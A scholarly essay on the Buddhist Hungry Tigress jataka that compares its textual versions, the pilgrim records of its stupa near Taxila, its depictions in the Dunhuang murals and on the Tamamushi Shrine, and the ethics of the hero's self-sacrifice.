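# The Hungry Tigress Jataka: Its Versions, Its Images and the Ethics of Self-Sacrifice for Animals

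## What is the story of the hungry tigress, and how do its versions differ?

The story of the hungry tigress is one of the best-known Buddhist tales of the Buddha's earlier lives. A young man comes across a starving tigress who has just given birth and is about to eat her cubs. He gives her his body to eat instead, and many lives later he becomes the Buddha. Versions from India, China, Tibet and Sri Lanka differ on whether the man was a prince or a hermit, how many cubs there were, exactly how he died, and who mourned him.

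The story assumes that beings die and are reborn as humans, animals, gods or inhabitants of a hell, depending on how they have acted. Becoming a Buddha takes an enormous number of lives, and Buddhists call someone on the way there a bodhisattva. A jataka is a story about one of the Buddha's former lives, with the bodhisattva as its hero. It usually ends with the Buddha telling his listeners who each character has since become; the king in the story, for example, is now his father. Over his many lives the bodhisattva practises a set of virtues called the perfections. The tigress story usually illustrates dana, the perfection of giving or generosity.

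In some of these stories, the bodhisattva gives away his body or a part of it. Ohnuma (2006), in *Head, Eyes, Flesh, Blood*, treats these tales as a separate subgenre, the "gift of the body", and follows it through Sanskrit, Pali, Chinese and Tibetan literature from the third century BCE to the late medieval period. The hero may be a king, an ascetic, an elephant, a hare or a serpent. He leaps into fires, gouges out his eyes, rips out his own tusks, and in one case lets mosquitoes drink his blood. Compared with some of these tales, the story of a man who feeds himself to a tigress is not especially strange.

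### The hermit and the prince

The most polished telling opens the Jatakamala, a collection of thirty-four jatakas in Sanskrit prose and verse by the poet Aryasura, whom the Tsadra Foundation places in the fourth century. J. S. Speyer's 1895 English translation is online at Ancient Buddhist Texts as *Jātakamālā or Garland of Birth Stories*. Aryasura says that his own teacher celebrated the tale before him.

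His bodhisattva is born into a rich family of brahmins, the priestly class, and is brilliantly educated. He takes no pleasure in wealth or fame, so he leaves home to live as an ascetic on a mountain plateau. Disciples gather round him, and even the wild animals nearby stop hurting one another, which seems slightly inconsistent with what happens next. One day he is walking among the mountain caves with a disciple, Ajita, when he sees a young tigress below, hollow-eyed and barely able to move after giving birth. Her cubs come to her for milk, trusting her. She roars at them as if they were strangers and looks at them as food.

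The ascetic, shaken, tells Ajita to hurry and find the tigress some food, but this is a pretext. Once alone, he reasons that there is no point in looking for meat from another body when he has a whole one himself. After some further argument with himself, he throws himself off the cliff. The tigress looks up at the sound of the fall, leaves her cubs, rushes to the corpse and eats it. Ajita returns empty-handed and finds her feeding, and his admiration holds back his grief. He tells the other disciples, and they and a crowd of gods and spirits cover the ground where the bones lie with garlands, jewels and sandalwood powder. Aryasura never counts the cubs or mentions mourning parents. He also doesn't formally identify the characters with people from the Buddha's lifetime, and says only that the ascetic was the Buddha in a former birth.

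The other main version is a chapter of the Golden Light Sutra, a scripture of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that treats the bodhisattva's path as the ideal. Peter Alan Roberts translated the shortest of its three Tibetan forms for 84000's *The Sūtra of the Sublime Golden Light (3)* (2024). This version begins with the Buddha travelling with a thousand monks. He presses his foot on the ground, and a stupa (a mound or tower that holds relics) rises out of the earth. His attendant Ananda opens it and finds golden caskets containing bones as white as snow, and the Buddha pays homage to them. Ananda asks why someone above all the world should honour anybody's bones, and the Buddha answers by telling the story of the tigress.

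King Maharatha has three sons, who wander away from their attendants in a park and into a great forest. The eldest is afraid of wild beasts, the second is afraid of being parted from those he loves, and the youngest, Mahasattva, is not afraid. They find a tigress who gave birth seven days earlier and is too weak to hunt, with her five cubs around her. The brothers discuss how tigers eat fresh meat and warm blood, and who would give up his body for her. The eldest says it would be hard. They walk on, and Mahasattva keeps looking back.

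Then he sends the other two ahead, telling them, "I have something of my own to do." He hangs his clothes on a branch, prays to reach enlightenment for the benefit of all beings, and lies down in front of the tigress, but she is too weak to attack him. He gets up and looks for a weapon, finds none, cuts his own throat with a piece of old, hard bamboo and falls before her. The earth shakes six times, the sun goes dark and flowers rain from the sky. The tigress soon eats all of him but his bones.

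The death comes early, and most of the chapter is about the family. It recounts their grief twice, first in prose with some verses and then in a long verse retelling. The brothers come back, find the clothes and scattered hair, and faint on the bones. The queen has terrible omens. In the prose, both parents hurry to the spot and collapse, and the queen writhes on the ground like a fish on dry land. They take off their jewellery, make offerings to the bones and lay them to rest in a stupa. At the end, the Buddha says that he was Mahasattva, his parents were the king and queen, and the two brothers were Maitreya, who will be the next Buddha, and the bodhisattva Manjushri. The tigress was Mahaprajapati, the aunt who brought him up, and the cubs were five monks.

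Aryasura's version has none of this weeping. Its only human witness is a disciple who praises the deed, so the death reads as an achievement. The sutra also treats it as an achievement, but one that devastates the hero's family. The two versions share the awkward detail that the hero sends his companions away before he acts so that nobody can stop him.

### Other tellings

These two versions are the main representatives of two groups. Matsumura (2010), in *The Vyaghri-Jataka Known to Sri Lankan Buddhists*, sorted the surviving versions by their hero, and she listed them again, with dates, in *A Unique Vyāghrī-jātaka Version from Gandhāra* (2012). (*Vyaghri-jataka* is Sanskrit for "tigress jataka".) In one group the hero is Prince Mahasattva. This group includes the Golden Light Sutra, the *Sutra of the Wise and the Foolish*, which Chinese monks compiled in the fifth century from stories they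 had heard in Turfan on the Silk Road, and three lesser Chinese texts, one of which copies its tigress story more or less directly from the Golden Light. In the other group the hero is a brahmin ascetic. This group includes the version by Aryasura, whom Matsumura dates more cautiously to between the fourth and sixth centuries, the Sanskrit story collection *Divyavadana*, a chapter by the Kashmiri poet Kshemendra, and a short version in a Chinese collection whose translator, Kang Senghui, died in 280. That is the earliest date on Matsumura's list. It does not prove that the ascetic came before the prince, since a translation only shows that a story is at least that old, but it does mean that we can't assume the prince was the original hero just because he became more famous.

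One version fits neither group and is by far the most eventful. Fasheng (c. 406–479), a monk from Turfan, translated it into Chinese. Matsumura thinks he probably got the original in Gandhara, in the northwest of the Indian subcontinent, at the place where people said the sacrifice had happened. The hero, a crown prince named Candanamati, loves giving to the poor but worries that he will ruin his family. So he slips away to another kingdom, sells himself as a slave for a thousand gold coins, and gives the money away. While gathering firewood for his master, he finds a hoard of medicinal sandalwood, cures the local king of leprosy with it, and wins his freedom. He goes home, then leaves again and joins a community of ascetics in the mountains.

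Candanamati sees a tigress with seven cubs, freezing in the snow at the bottom of a gorge. This time the hero announces his plan, telling his teacher and five hundred fellow ascetics. The teacher objects that he is young and still has much to learn. Candanamati answers that he once vowed to give his body a thousand times, that he has already done so nine hundred and ninety-nine times, and that this is the last. He climbs a precipice, jumps, and lands dead in front of the tigress. His parents build a stupa over the bones. He is both prince and ascetic, and the only one of the three heroes who has to defend his decision to someone who disagrees.

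Some details also appear in both groups, and storytellers evidently felt free to change them. Hino (2014), in *The Vyaghri-jataka in the Extant Versions of the Suvarnabhasottamasutra*, sorted the same material by the number of cubs, and the resulting groups do not match Matsumura's. A tigress with two cubs appears with the prince in the *Wise and the Foolish* and with the ascetic in the *Divyavadana*. Kshemendra's ascetic, like Mahasattva, stabs his throat with bamboo in front of a tigress who gave birth seven days before. Kshemendra also wrote a second tigress story, with two cubs and a prince who is not called Mahasattva.

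| Version and date | Hero | Cubs | How he dies | Identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aryasura's Jatakamala, 4th to 6th century | Brahmin ascetic | Not counted | Leaps from a cliff | Only the hero, as the Buddha |
| Golden Light Sutra in Chinese, translated by Dharmakshema (385–433) and by Yijing (703) | Prince Mahasattva | Seven | In Yijing, survives a leap, then uses bamboo | Tigress: Mahaprajapati. Cubs: five monks, Shariputra and Maudgalyayana |
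| Golden Light Sutra in Sanskrit, and in Tibetan from Sanskrit; an expanded text | Prince Mahasattva | Five | Bamboo in the prose, a cliff in the verse | Tigress: Mahaprajapati. Cubs: five monks |
| *Sutra of the Wise and the Foolish*, 5th century | Prince Mahasattva | Two | Throws himself down, stabs himself with sharp wood | Tigress and cubs: a mother and two thieves whom the Buddha saves |
| Fasheng's translation, 5th century | Prince Candanamati, later an ascetic | Seven | Leaps into a gorge | Matsumura's outline gives none |
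| *Divyavadana*, undated in Matsumura's list | Ascetic Brahmaprabha | Two | Throws himself down, uses a sword | Tigress: Kaundinya. Cubs: Nanda and Rahula |

The *Mahavastu*, an early Sanskrit life of the Buddha, contains a "Vyaghri-jataka" that also features a tigress, but it is a different story, in which nobody starves or gives up his body. Marciniak (2023) edited and translated it in *Vyāghrī jātaka in the Mahāvastu and Fobenxingji jing*. It is a fable about choosing a king. The four-legged animals have no ruler, so they agree to be ruled by whoever reaches the Himalaya first. A tigress wins, but the others are ashamed to have lost to a female and decide that her husband will be king instead. She turns down a bull and an elephant before accepting a lion.

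The Theravada Buddhists of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia keep their scriptures in Pali and have the largest and most famous jataka collection. An end note in Ancient Buddhist Texts points out that the tigress story is also missing from that collection and from the Cariyapitaka, a shorter Pali book about the Buddha's former lives. Scholars have therefore usually considered it a northern story. But Sri Lankans have long known it. Matsumura notes that the Chinese pilgrim Faxian, who was on the island around 410 to 412, heard a royal messenger proclaim the bodhisattva's great deeds, including the one in the tigress story, at the festival of the Tooth Relic. Matsumura has also seen at least two paintings of the story there. How the story reached Sri Lanka is unclear, though northern and southern Buddhists had plenty of contact.

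Hardy, in *A Manual of Budhism*, a nineteenth-century account of Buddhism in Ceylon, retells a Sinhalese version clearly related to Aryasura's. The hero is a brahmin ascetic called Brahma, who has five hundred followers. He sends his chief disciple, who will one day be the Buddha Maitreya, to look for bones or scraps. Then, exclaiming "May I by this become a Budha!", he stands in the tigress's way, and she springs from the rock and tears him to pieces. This scene is harsher because the tigress kills him, whereas in Aryasura she finds a corpse and in the sutra a man who has cut his own throat. The Sinhalese version also places the episode near the very beginning of the Buddha's career, in the age when he has only just formed the wish to become a Buddha.

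### Five cubs or seven?

The number of cubs is some of the best evidence for how the most influential version came about. Hino begins with a difference between texts of the Golden Light Sutra. In the Sanskrit text and the Tibetan translations made from Sanskrit, the tigress has five cubs, who turn out at the end to be five monks. In the Chinese translations she has seven, who turn out to be the five monks plus Shariputra and Maudgalyayana, the Buddha's two chief disciples. The number of cubs is therefore consistent within each text.

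Hino doesn't think the Chinese translators made a mistake or added the two famous disciples because they were reluctant to leave them out. Dharmakshema's early fifth-century translation is the shortest and simplest surviving form of the whole sutra, so it is the most likely to be close to the original. The Sanskrit text is an expanded version.

Right after the line that makes the cubs five monks, every Sanskrit manuscript has a scrap of text, with small variations, that does not parse: *dvayo suto visyati asit*. It seems to mention "two" and a "son" or "cub". Modern editors, including Johannes Nobel, left it out of the printed text because they considered it beyond repair. But in 1940 the Japanese scholar Hokei Izumi proposed that it was the corrupted remnant of a sentence saying that the two cubs were Maudgalyayana and Shariputra. If he was right, the Sanskrit once had seven cubs too, and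 somebody changed the number in the prose to five but left in part of the sentence about the other two.

Hino then cites contradictions between the chapter's prose and its verse. Mahasattva cuts his throat with bamboo in the prose but leaps from a cliff in the verse. In the prose, the queen dreams that her breasts are cut off, that her teeth fall out and that a hawk carries away one of three young doves. In the verse, she still dreams of the hawk and the doves, but the other omens happen while she is awake. Blood comes from her breasts in place of milk, and her body hurts as if pierced by needles. Yijing's Chinese version changes the prose account of the prince's death, almost certainly to reconcile it with the verse. According to the notes in 84000, the prince leaps from the mountain in Yijing's prose, but gods catch him unharmed, and he then dies by the bamboo.

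Finally, Hino checks the parallels in other books. Some have seven cubs, some have two, many give no number, and none has five. He concludes that the original chapter had seven cubs and all the contradictions. The line of copies behind the Chinese kept the seven cubs and smoothed out the contradictions. The other line, the surviving Sanskrit, kept the contradictions and the broken sentence and changed only the number of cubs. Since no other text matches the sutra's version closely enough to be its source, he infers that this version began in the sutra.

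Those are two conclusions, and the first is much better founded. The case for seven rests on the older Chinese translation, the absence of five anywhere else, and the broken line, which nobody would have had a reason to invent. The argument is slightly circular, because Izumi knew the Chinese when he guessed what the broken line meant. Hino also admits that he cannot explain why an editor would change only the number. A fairly simple possibility is that the line about the two disciples got garbled first. A later copyist would then have had seven cubs in the prose and only five monks to match them with, and would have changed the seven to five.

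The second conclusion, that this version originated in the sutra, is less certain. It relies on the lack of a known source, but much of Indian Buddhist literature is lost. The contradictions do not settle it either, since they would also be expected if a compiler had joined separate prose and verse tellings, both older than the sutra. Something similar happens in the *Mahavastu*'s fable, where Marciniak finds that the prose is a later elaboration of the verses. The prince's fatal leap from a height in the verse telling is also how Aryasura's hermit and Candanamati die. Candanamati's tigress even has seven cubs, though Fasheng's source could have borrowed those from the sutra. Hino offers his account only as the most plausible one for now, which seems too cautious about the seven cubs but about right for where the story originated.

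## How did the story become a place of pilgrimage and a subject of painting?

By about 400 CE, Buddhists in the northwest of the Indian subcontinent could show visitors the spot where the tigress had eaten the bodhisattva. Chinese pilgrims went there for more than two centuries, and several of them wrote down what they found. In the same period, painters began to depict the story, first in the cave temples of Central Asia and China and then in Japan.

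### The stupa near Taxila

The earliest of these visitors was Faxian, a monk who left China in 399. In *The Travels of Fa-Hien*, James Legge's translation of his account, he travels two days east from Taxila, in what is now northern Pakistan, to the place where the bodhisattva fed himself to the tigress. He finds a large stupa there, covered in precious materials. Kings, ministers and ordinary people from the surrounding countries competed to make offerings at it, and people brought flowers and lamps in a constant stream. Taxila had a matching stupa where the bodhisattva had given away his head. Local people counted both among four great stupas, and the other two stood where he had given away his eyes and where he had cut off his own flesh to save a dove.

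Fasheng, who translated the version in which the prince sells himself into slavery, made the journey about twenty-five years after Faxian. His travel book is lost, but a note at the end of his translation describes the site. The Korean edition prints this note in smaller, indented characters, like a later addition. Matsumura found that in two Japanese manuscripts the note follows the story without a break, in writing of the same size, and she concludes that Fasheng wrote it himself.

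According to the note, a monastery with a preaching hall and five thousand monks stood at the foot of the mountain, east of the stupa. People with leprosy, mental illness, blindness, deafness and lameness came from many countries. They burned incense, lit lamps, swept and repaired the place, bowed and confessed, and went away cured. More than a hundred people of every rank were always there, and as soon as one left another arrived.

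Beal's *Buddhist records of the Western world* translates the report of two later visitors, Song Yun and Huisheng. The empress dowager of China's Northern Wei dynasty had sent them west in about 518 to collect Buddhist books. They describe a high mountain with tame stags and many-coloured flowers, and a temple called "Collected Bones" with more than three hundred monks. They used some of their travel money to build a pagoda at the top of the mountain, with an inscription on the great merits of the Wei dynasty.

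Xuanzang, the most famous of the Chinese pilgrims, visited in the seventh century and left the fullest description of the site. In *The Great Tang Dynasty Record of the Western Regions* he says that the soil and plants there were dark red, as if stained with blood. Visitors felt uneasy, as though they had prickles in their backs, and pitied the prince whether or not they believed the story. One stone stupa marked the place where he took pity on the tigress. A second, more than two hundred feet high, stood to the north among hundreds of smaller stupas and niches. Xuanzang reports that sick people walked round it and most recovered.

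Xuanzang reports a monastery with more than a hundred monks at the site. Matsumura writes that the stupa and temple were almost deserted by then, but Xuanzang doesn't say so, though he does call other monasteries around Taxila deserted. The site had probably shrunk since Song Yun's visit, when it had three hundred monks. The decline since Fasheng's time is harder to measure because his figure of five thousand is hard to believe. Xuanzang gives the same figure for all the monks in Kashmir, who lived in more than a hundred monasteries.

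The pilgrims also disagree about who died there. In Fasheng's account, the hero is a prince who became an ascetic, and in Song Yun's, the future Buddha is also practising austerities when he gives up his body. Xuanzang names the hero as Prince Mahasattva, who pricks himself with a dry bamboo splinter so that the tigress can drink his blood and recover her strength. The local guides may have switched to the version in the Golden Light Sutra by then, or Xuanzang may have known that version from China and told it instead of what he heard there.

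The site of the sacrifice is also uncertain. Faxian's directions lead east from Taxila. Song Yun's lead south-east for eight days from the capital of Udyana, a kingdom in the mountains to the north. Xuanzang first crosses the Indus from Taxila, which is east of the river, so that should have put him on the west bank.

One candidate is Mankiala, about 35 kilometres from Rawalpindi, where people still call a large ruin the "body offering" stupa. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in June 2025 that a Pakistani and South Korean team had excavated there the year before and found meditation cells around the stupa. Dawn gives the stupa's traditional date as the reign of the Kushan emperor Kanishka, in the second century. In 1830 a general named Ventura dug down through the middle and found coins of Kanishka and his successor Huvishka in the lowest deposit. The coins suggest a slightly later date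 but do not connect the building with a tigress.

The rival candidate is Banj, a mountain west of the Indus. According to Quaritch's *Discoveries at Mahaban and Banj*, a bookseller's description of a rare report, the archaeologist Aurel Stein surveyed the area in 1904–5 and identified ruins on the mountain as the place of the body offering. Mankiala fits Faxian's directions, but Banj fits the other two itineraries better and so seems slightly more likely. People at more than one place may also have claimed the event.

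Namo Buddha, a pilgrimage site in Nepal well over a thousand kilometres from Taxila, is now also said to be the place of the sacrifice. UNC's *Namo Buddha* describes an old stupa and a large new monastery there that commemorate it. A Buddhist guide to the Kathmandu Valley, translated by Keith Dowman, includes a prayer to Namo Buddha alongside Swayambhunath and Boudhnath, the two great stupas of Kathmandu. The prayer shows how highly worshippers regard the site, but it isn't evidence that the story began there, and none of the Chinese pilgrims quoted here places the tigress near Nepal.

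### Several princes in one picture

Song Yun came from Dunhuang, an oasis town on the Silk Road at the western edge of China. By the time he left for India, a mural of the tigress had been there for about a generation. It is on the south wall of Cave 254 in the Mogao Caves, a group of nearly five hundred decorated cave temples just outside the town. *Bodily Transfer and Sacrificial Gestures* (Martin, 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Utah, dates the cave to around 475–490, under the Northern Wei.

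The painters of Cave 254 wanted to show the whole story in one picture, so they painted the prince repeatedly in a crowded composition, each time at a different moment. The viewer has to work out the order.

In Martin's reading, the story starts at the top right, runs down that side, crosses to the left and climbs again. The prince kneels with his left arm raised and his right arm pressed to his chest. Next to this figure he appears again, diving with his palms together, and the kneeling prince's raised hand almost touches the diving prince's leg. At the bottom right he lies on the ground, knees bent and one hand above his head, while the tigress and her cubs eat him. His face is calm each time. At the bottom left, one mourner collects his bones, and his mother stands in despair. His parents also hold his body, which is whole again, the mother at the head and the father at the feet. At the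 top left, celestial beings fly around a white three-storeyed pagoda with turquoise roofs. The pagoda, the Chinese form of a stupa, presumably holds the bones.

The kneeling figure affects how we interpret the prince's death. If the hand at his chest is driving a splinter into his neck, then the painters combined the bamboo stabbing from the Golden Light's prose with the leap from its verse, one straight after the other. The *Sutra of the Wise and the Foolish* also has both a fall and a stabbing. But Martin mentions no weapon, and a kneeling man with a raised arm could just as well be making a vow.

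Martin compares the mural with two tellings by the eleventh-century poet Kshemendra. The Golden Light chapter begins and ends with a stupa, so Martin is mistaken in saying at one point that no text of the story mentions one. Matsumura notes that in the *Wise and the Foolish*, too, a stupa with the bones rises before the Buddha's sermon and sinks back afterwards. Both texts were available in Chinese in the fifth century, and the mural almost certainly follows one of them or a mixture, since Aryasura's hermit has no parents to mourn him. The number of cubs in the mural would help to decide, because the Chinese Golden Light has seven and the *Wise and the Foolish* two, but Martin doesn't count them.

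The intact body is more puzzling, because in the sutra the tigress leaves only bones. Martin treats it as a miracle that lets the parents see their son once more. A simpler explanation may be that a mother cradling her son's head makes a much more moving painting than a mother with a heap of bones.

Martin also reports earlier art historians' views on the mural's purpose. Julia Murray counts seven scenes and thinks that viewers who didn't already know the story would struggle to follow them. Stanley Abe agrees, and infers that the painting was never the main way of telling it. Somebody may have told the story aloud in front of the mural, or worshippers may have used the mural for visualisation, a form of meditation in which they called up images of Buddhas. Either way, the painters could concentrate on the drama without having to make the sequence clear. Abe's inference is reasonable, but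 it rests mostly on how confusing the mural is, and the painters may not have intended it to be confusing.

Hsio-Yen Shih looks at the mural on the opposite wall, which shows King Sibi giving his own flesh to a hawk to save a dove, both of them gods in disguise. Somebody evidently planned the two murals as a pair. They also depict two of the four gifts for which Faxian found great stupas in the northwest, although both stories were popular enough for this to be a coincidence.

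A large square pillar stands in the middle of the cave, and Abe thinks it represents a stupa. Martin builds on this, suggesting that worshippers would have faced the Buddha in the front of the pillar, turned left past the tigress, gone round the back and come out past King Sibi. They would have been walking around a stupa, as the sick did at the site near Taxila, with the sacrifice to the tigress painted on the wall beside them. This makes good sense of the pagoda in the mural. Martin also says that the cave becomes the inside of a pagoda and so the body of the Buddha, but the layout alone can't establish that.

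Martin also suggests that travellers' experience of real stupas influenced the painted one, and cites Song Yun's journey. But Song Yun set out about thirty years too late to have influenced the painting. Faxian and Fasheng had both returned home well before the cave was painted, so they or other travellers could have brought news of the stupa to Dunhuang.

Later painters at Mogao arranged the story differently. In Cave 428, which dates from the Northern Zhou dynasty (557–581), the episodes run in order along horizontal strips. This makes the story much easier to read without a storyteller, but it loses the best thing about Cave 254, where the prince's decision, fall and death are crowded together.

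### The Tamamushi Shrine

The best-known Japanese version is on the Tamamushi Shrine, a miniature palace of camphor and cypress wood on a tall base. It belongs to Horyuji, a temple near Nara. Columbia University's *Tamamushi no zushi 玉虫厨子* gives the shrine's height as 226.6 centimetres and dates it to the middle of the seventh century. Wang (2022), in *Beetles and the Buddha*, prefers a date early in that century.

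*Tamamushi* means "jewel beetle". The makers laid iridescent beetle wings under openwork of gilt bronze, and estimates of the number range from 2,600 to 9,083. Wang mentions that somebody once asked the art historian Ishida Hisatoyo what could justify killing thousands of beetles to make a Buddhist object. The question is fair, since the shrine has a story of self-sacrifice for animals on its side. Ishida replied that the wings might have symbolized rising above a corrupt world, which Wang considers largely speculative.

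The tigress panel is on one side of the base. It shows the prince three times, without his family, along a downward path that makes the order of events clear. At the upper left he hangs his robe on a branch. In the centre he dives head first from the cliff. At the lower right he lies among the tigers, who are pulling the entrails out of his belly, and stalks of bamboo cut across the scene.

Wang follows the art historian Akiko Walley in tracing the panel to the Golden Light Sutra because the panel shows seven cubs. The cubs rule out the *Wise and the Foolish* but not Fasheng's version, in which the tigress also has seven. The robe is better evidence, because Mahasattva hangs his clothes on a branch in the sutra but not in Matsumura's outline of Fasheng's story. The bamboo also points to the sutra.

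The painting shows the prince diving, although Wang notes that he stabs his neck in the text. The sutra's verse does have him leap, at least in the surviving Sanskrit, and the painter may also have been copying other pictures. Wang thinks the composition most likely derives from murals like those at Dunhuang, and sees some resemblance to earlier paintings at Kizil, a group of caves further west on the Silk Road.

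The opposite side of the base shows another man in mid-air. He is a brahmin ascetic in the Himalayas, often called the Himalaya Boy, and is also the Buddha in a former life. The god Indra comes to him disguised as a man-eating demon and recites half of a Buddhist verse. The ascetic agrees to be eaten in exchange for the other half. After hearing it, he throws himself from a tall tree, and Indra drops the disguise and catches him. The two panels match in design, but unlike the ascetic, the prince gets nothing from the tigress in return for his body, and he dies.

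Wang argues that the shrine was meant to heal. Smallpox probably reached Japan in the sixth century, at about the same time as Buddhism. According to the early chronicles, courtiers argued over whether the epidemics were punishment for accepting the foreign religion or for persecuting it. People commissioned Buddhist images for sick members of the ruling family because doing so earned merit they could pass on to the patient. When Prince Shotoku fell ill around 622, his wife, sons and retainers commissioned a statue that is still at Horyuji, and its inscription gives his recovery as one of its purposes.

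The colours of the shimmering beetle wings could have made them look medicinal as well as divine. Wang explains that Chinese medicine credited certain combinations of colours with healing power. In 756 a Japanese empress gave a temple medicines that included "five-coloured dragon teeth", which were really fossil elephant molars. Wang also sees red dots on the demon's swollen body and takes them for smallpox sores.

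The inscription on the statue is the strongest part of this case. It shows what powerful patrons at this temple wanted from Buddhist objects, and it makes a healing purpose for the shrine quite plausible. But Wang has no such inscription for the shrine itself. The smallpox argument is weaker, because Wang acknowledges that some scholars date the first unmistakable outbreak in Japan to 735, and that nobody can be sure the earlier words for "sores" all mean the same disease. The picture Wang compares with the dots is a seventeenth-century copy of a scroll made sometime between 794 and 1185, and a demon might have spots for other reasons.

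The tigress panel is also an odd choice for a sickroom, because nobody in it recovers. Wang explains the choice by reading the panel together with the front of the base, where the Buddha's relics rise towards heaven amid incense. In Wang's reading, the bodhisattva's mortal body falls on both sides and his relics rise in the middle, so the paintings together show him overcoming death. This explains the design well, but the explanation doesn't depend on Japan having had smallpox.

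Other scholars explain the paintings without referring to disease. Ishida thought they taught freedom from attachment and compassion for other beings, and Walley thinks their common theme is giving. Walley's reading is the simplest, because both men on the base give away their bodies. It is compatible with Wang's, since a patron could have chosen pictures of extreme generosity for a shrine and still hoped that the shrine would keep the household alive.

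Fasheng and Xuanzang both saw sick people looking for cures at the tigress's stupa, which is evidence for a link between this story and healing that Wang doesn't use. It is unclear whether anyone at Horyuji knew about this when the shrine was new, but Fasheng's text, which mentions the cures, had certainly reached Japan by 768, the date of a surviving copy.

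## Why does the bodhisattva give his life, and should anyone follow him?

A painter could show the bodhisattva jumping, but not why he thought he should. Aryasura gives the fullest answer. Once Ajita has gone, the ascetic argues with himself for twelve verses. In the translation at Ancient Buddhist Texts, his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The tigress needs meat. Any other meat would have to come from another creature's body, and he has a whole body of his own available.
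2. He might not find other meat, and by looking for it he would lose the chance to do his duty.
3. His body is frail, impure and a source of suffering, so a wise man should be glad to spend it on someone else.
4. People ignore another's suffering only because they are attached to their own pleasure or because they are unable to help. He cannot feel pleasure while another suffers, and he is able to help.
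5. If he could help and didn't, he would burn with remorse as if he had done evil, even if the sufferer were a wrongdoer.
6. His corpse will keep the tigress from killing her cubs, and the cubs from dying by their mother's teeth.
7. His death will encourage the weak, confound the selfish and disappoint Mara, the tempter of Buddhist legend. It will also fulfil his old wish to help others with his own limbs, and soon bring him "Complete Wisdom", meaning Buddhahood.

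He then swears that he isn't acting from ambition, or to win fame, a kingdom, a place in heaven or even everlasting bliss for himself. He asks that, as surely as this is true, he may gain the power to take away the world's sorrow as the sun takes away darkness.

His argument depends mostly on what he says about indifference. He asks what could excuse him from helping the tigress, rather than why he should help her, and he finds only two possible excuses, neither of which he has. But he leaves out the excuse most people would give first, that others depend on them. He has numerous disciples, and Aryasura says that most of them reached perfection through his teaching, so he might well do more good by living to teach than by feeding the tigress once.

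The bodhisattva's contempt for his own body is the weakest part of his argument. If the body is as worthless as he says, it isn't much of a gift, and Ajita soon afterwards calls the same body precious for its virtues. Tigers' bodies are frail and impure too, so it's hard to see why he should die to save several of them.

Prince Mahasattva relies much more heavily on this contempt for the body. In 84000's translation of the Golden Light Sutra, he reflects that he has long supplied his "body of pus" with food, drink, beds and carriages, that it is like foam and full of worms, and that it will fall apart anyway. By giving it away he will obtain the "Dharma body", the changeless body of a Buddha, which is made of qualities such as meditation rather than flesh. These thoughts seem to be about his own gain and don't mention the tigress, although the narrator says that his heart was full of compassion.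 He prays for enlightenment in order to benefit all beings only when he is back beside her.

### Is it selfish?

If the hero expects to become a Buddha, he may be giving his life for his own gain. Aryasura's ascetic denies wanting anything for himself and says that he cares only for *pararthasiddhi*, which Speyer translates as securing the benefit of others. In his note at Ancient Buddhist Texts, Speyer adds that the word can also mean attaining the highest object, and that Aryasura apparently intended the ambiguity. The ascetic's denial can therefore also mean that he seeks the greatest reward.

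The pun suits much Buddhist thought. Santideva, an Indian monk and philosopher of the late seventh to mid-eighth century, wrote the *Bodhicaryavatara*, a long poem on how to live as a bodhisattva. Garfield, in *What is it Like to be a Bodhisattva?*, notes that for Santideva, seeking awakening for the sake of others is always in one's own interest in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* calls this kind of view the "Fortunate Coincidence Thesis", which holds that what we owe to others and what is good for us, properly understood, always or almost always agree. The entry points out that this makes it very hard to tell which of the two provides the justification.

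The same is true of the ascetic. He probably wants to become a Buddha for the sake of others, since a Buddha frees them from suffering. But helping the tigress never puts his Buddhahood at risk, so we can't tell which he would choose if he had to give up one or the other.

The Golden Light has evidence for both sides. Near the beginning, a bodhisattva recalls that giving food is a cause of long life, and wonders why the Buddha, who had fed hungry beings with his own flesh and blood, would live only eighty years. He assumes that generosity should benefit the giver. But after telling the tigress story, the Buddha says he would gladly stay in hell for ages to free a single being. This is the closest either version comes to separating the good of others from the hero's own.

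### Was there another way?

Aryasura's ascetic at least considers other food. He is right that hunting would kill another animal, but feeding the tigress a carcass would not. He also jumps before Ajita comes back from looking for food. Ajita finds nothing, which seems to vindicate the ascetic, but he can't have known that when he jumped. His best defence is that the tigress is already looking at her cubs as food, and a search could easily take too long.

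Mahasattva has less of an excuse. He is a king's son on an outing, his attendants are elsewhere in the forest, and he knows that tigers eat meat, yet none of the three princes suggests sending for some. Both heroes also assume that one meal will be enough. The tigress will be hungry again within days, so the cubs are safe only if she recovers enough to hunt, which is plausible but which neither man considers.

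The deception is harder to defend. Ajita leaves in good faith on a false errand. Mahasattva's excuse to his brothers is evasive rather than false, but it has the same effect. Candanamati, in Fasheng's version, announces his plan openly, and nobody stops him. Santideva might have excused the two deceptions, since he allows a compassionate person to do even forbidden things when they will bring some benefit. But Mahasattva's brothers then have to explain his death at home, and they say it would be better to die in the forest.

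Mahasattva doesn't think about his parents before he dies. His father says that the misery of losing a child is greater than the happiness of having one, and he fears that grief will also kill the queen and his two surviving sons. His mother asks what enemy has destroyed her son. If a compassionate man cannot feel pleasure while another suffers, then the suffering Mahasattva is about to cause his mother should trouble him too.

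In Fasheng's version, the family objects while the hero is still alive. Wisdom Library's *The Sutra Illustrating the Origins of the Stupa* gives the Chinese text. When Candanamati goes to live in the mountains, his father asks what sort of Way there can be in a son who causes such distress. The prince sends back word that death will part them anyway, that fathers and sons cannot save each other from it, and that he will save his parents first when he attains the Way. His mother then comes and tells him that people plant grain against hunger, dig wells against thirst, and raise a son to look after them in old age. He still refuses to come home. He hasn't yet met the tigress, so they are arguing about his leaving the palace, but he could have given the same answer about his death.

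Baodingshan's *The Buddha while in the Causal Stages (of Bodhisattvahood)* has a version in which the son answers his parents after he dies. Reborn in heaven, he sees them weeping so hard that they may die, and comes down to reproach them. Either answer might console a parent who was certain of rebirth and of the son's future Buddhahood. But in the Golden Light, the Buddha knows how the story ends and still devotes most of it to the family's grief.

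### Who may imitate him?

Candanamati's teacher objects mainly to his lack of training, which is slightly odd, because the prince has been in the mountains for many years. When the teacher hears about the vow to give up a thousand bodies, he stops objecting, says that the prince will surely attain the Way first, and asks him not to forget his teacher.

The prince has also just reached an advanced insight while standing in meditation on the clifftop, in which he saw the events of countless past ages. So the objection fails because he isn't the beginner his teacher takes him for, though it would be a good objection to almost anybody else.

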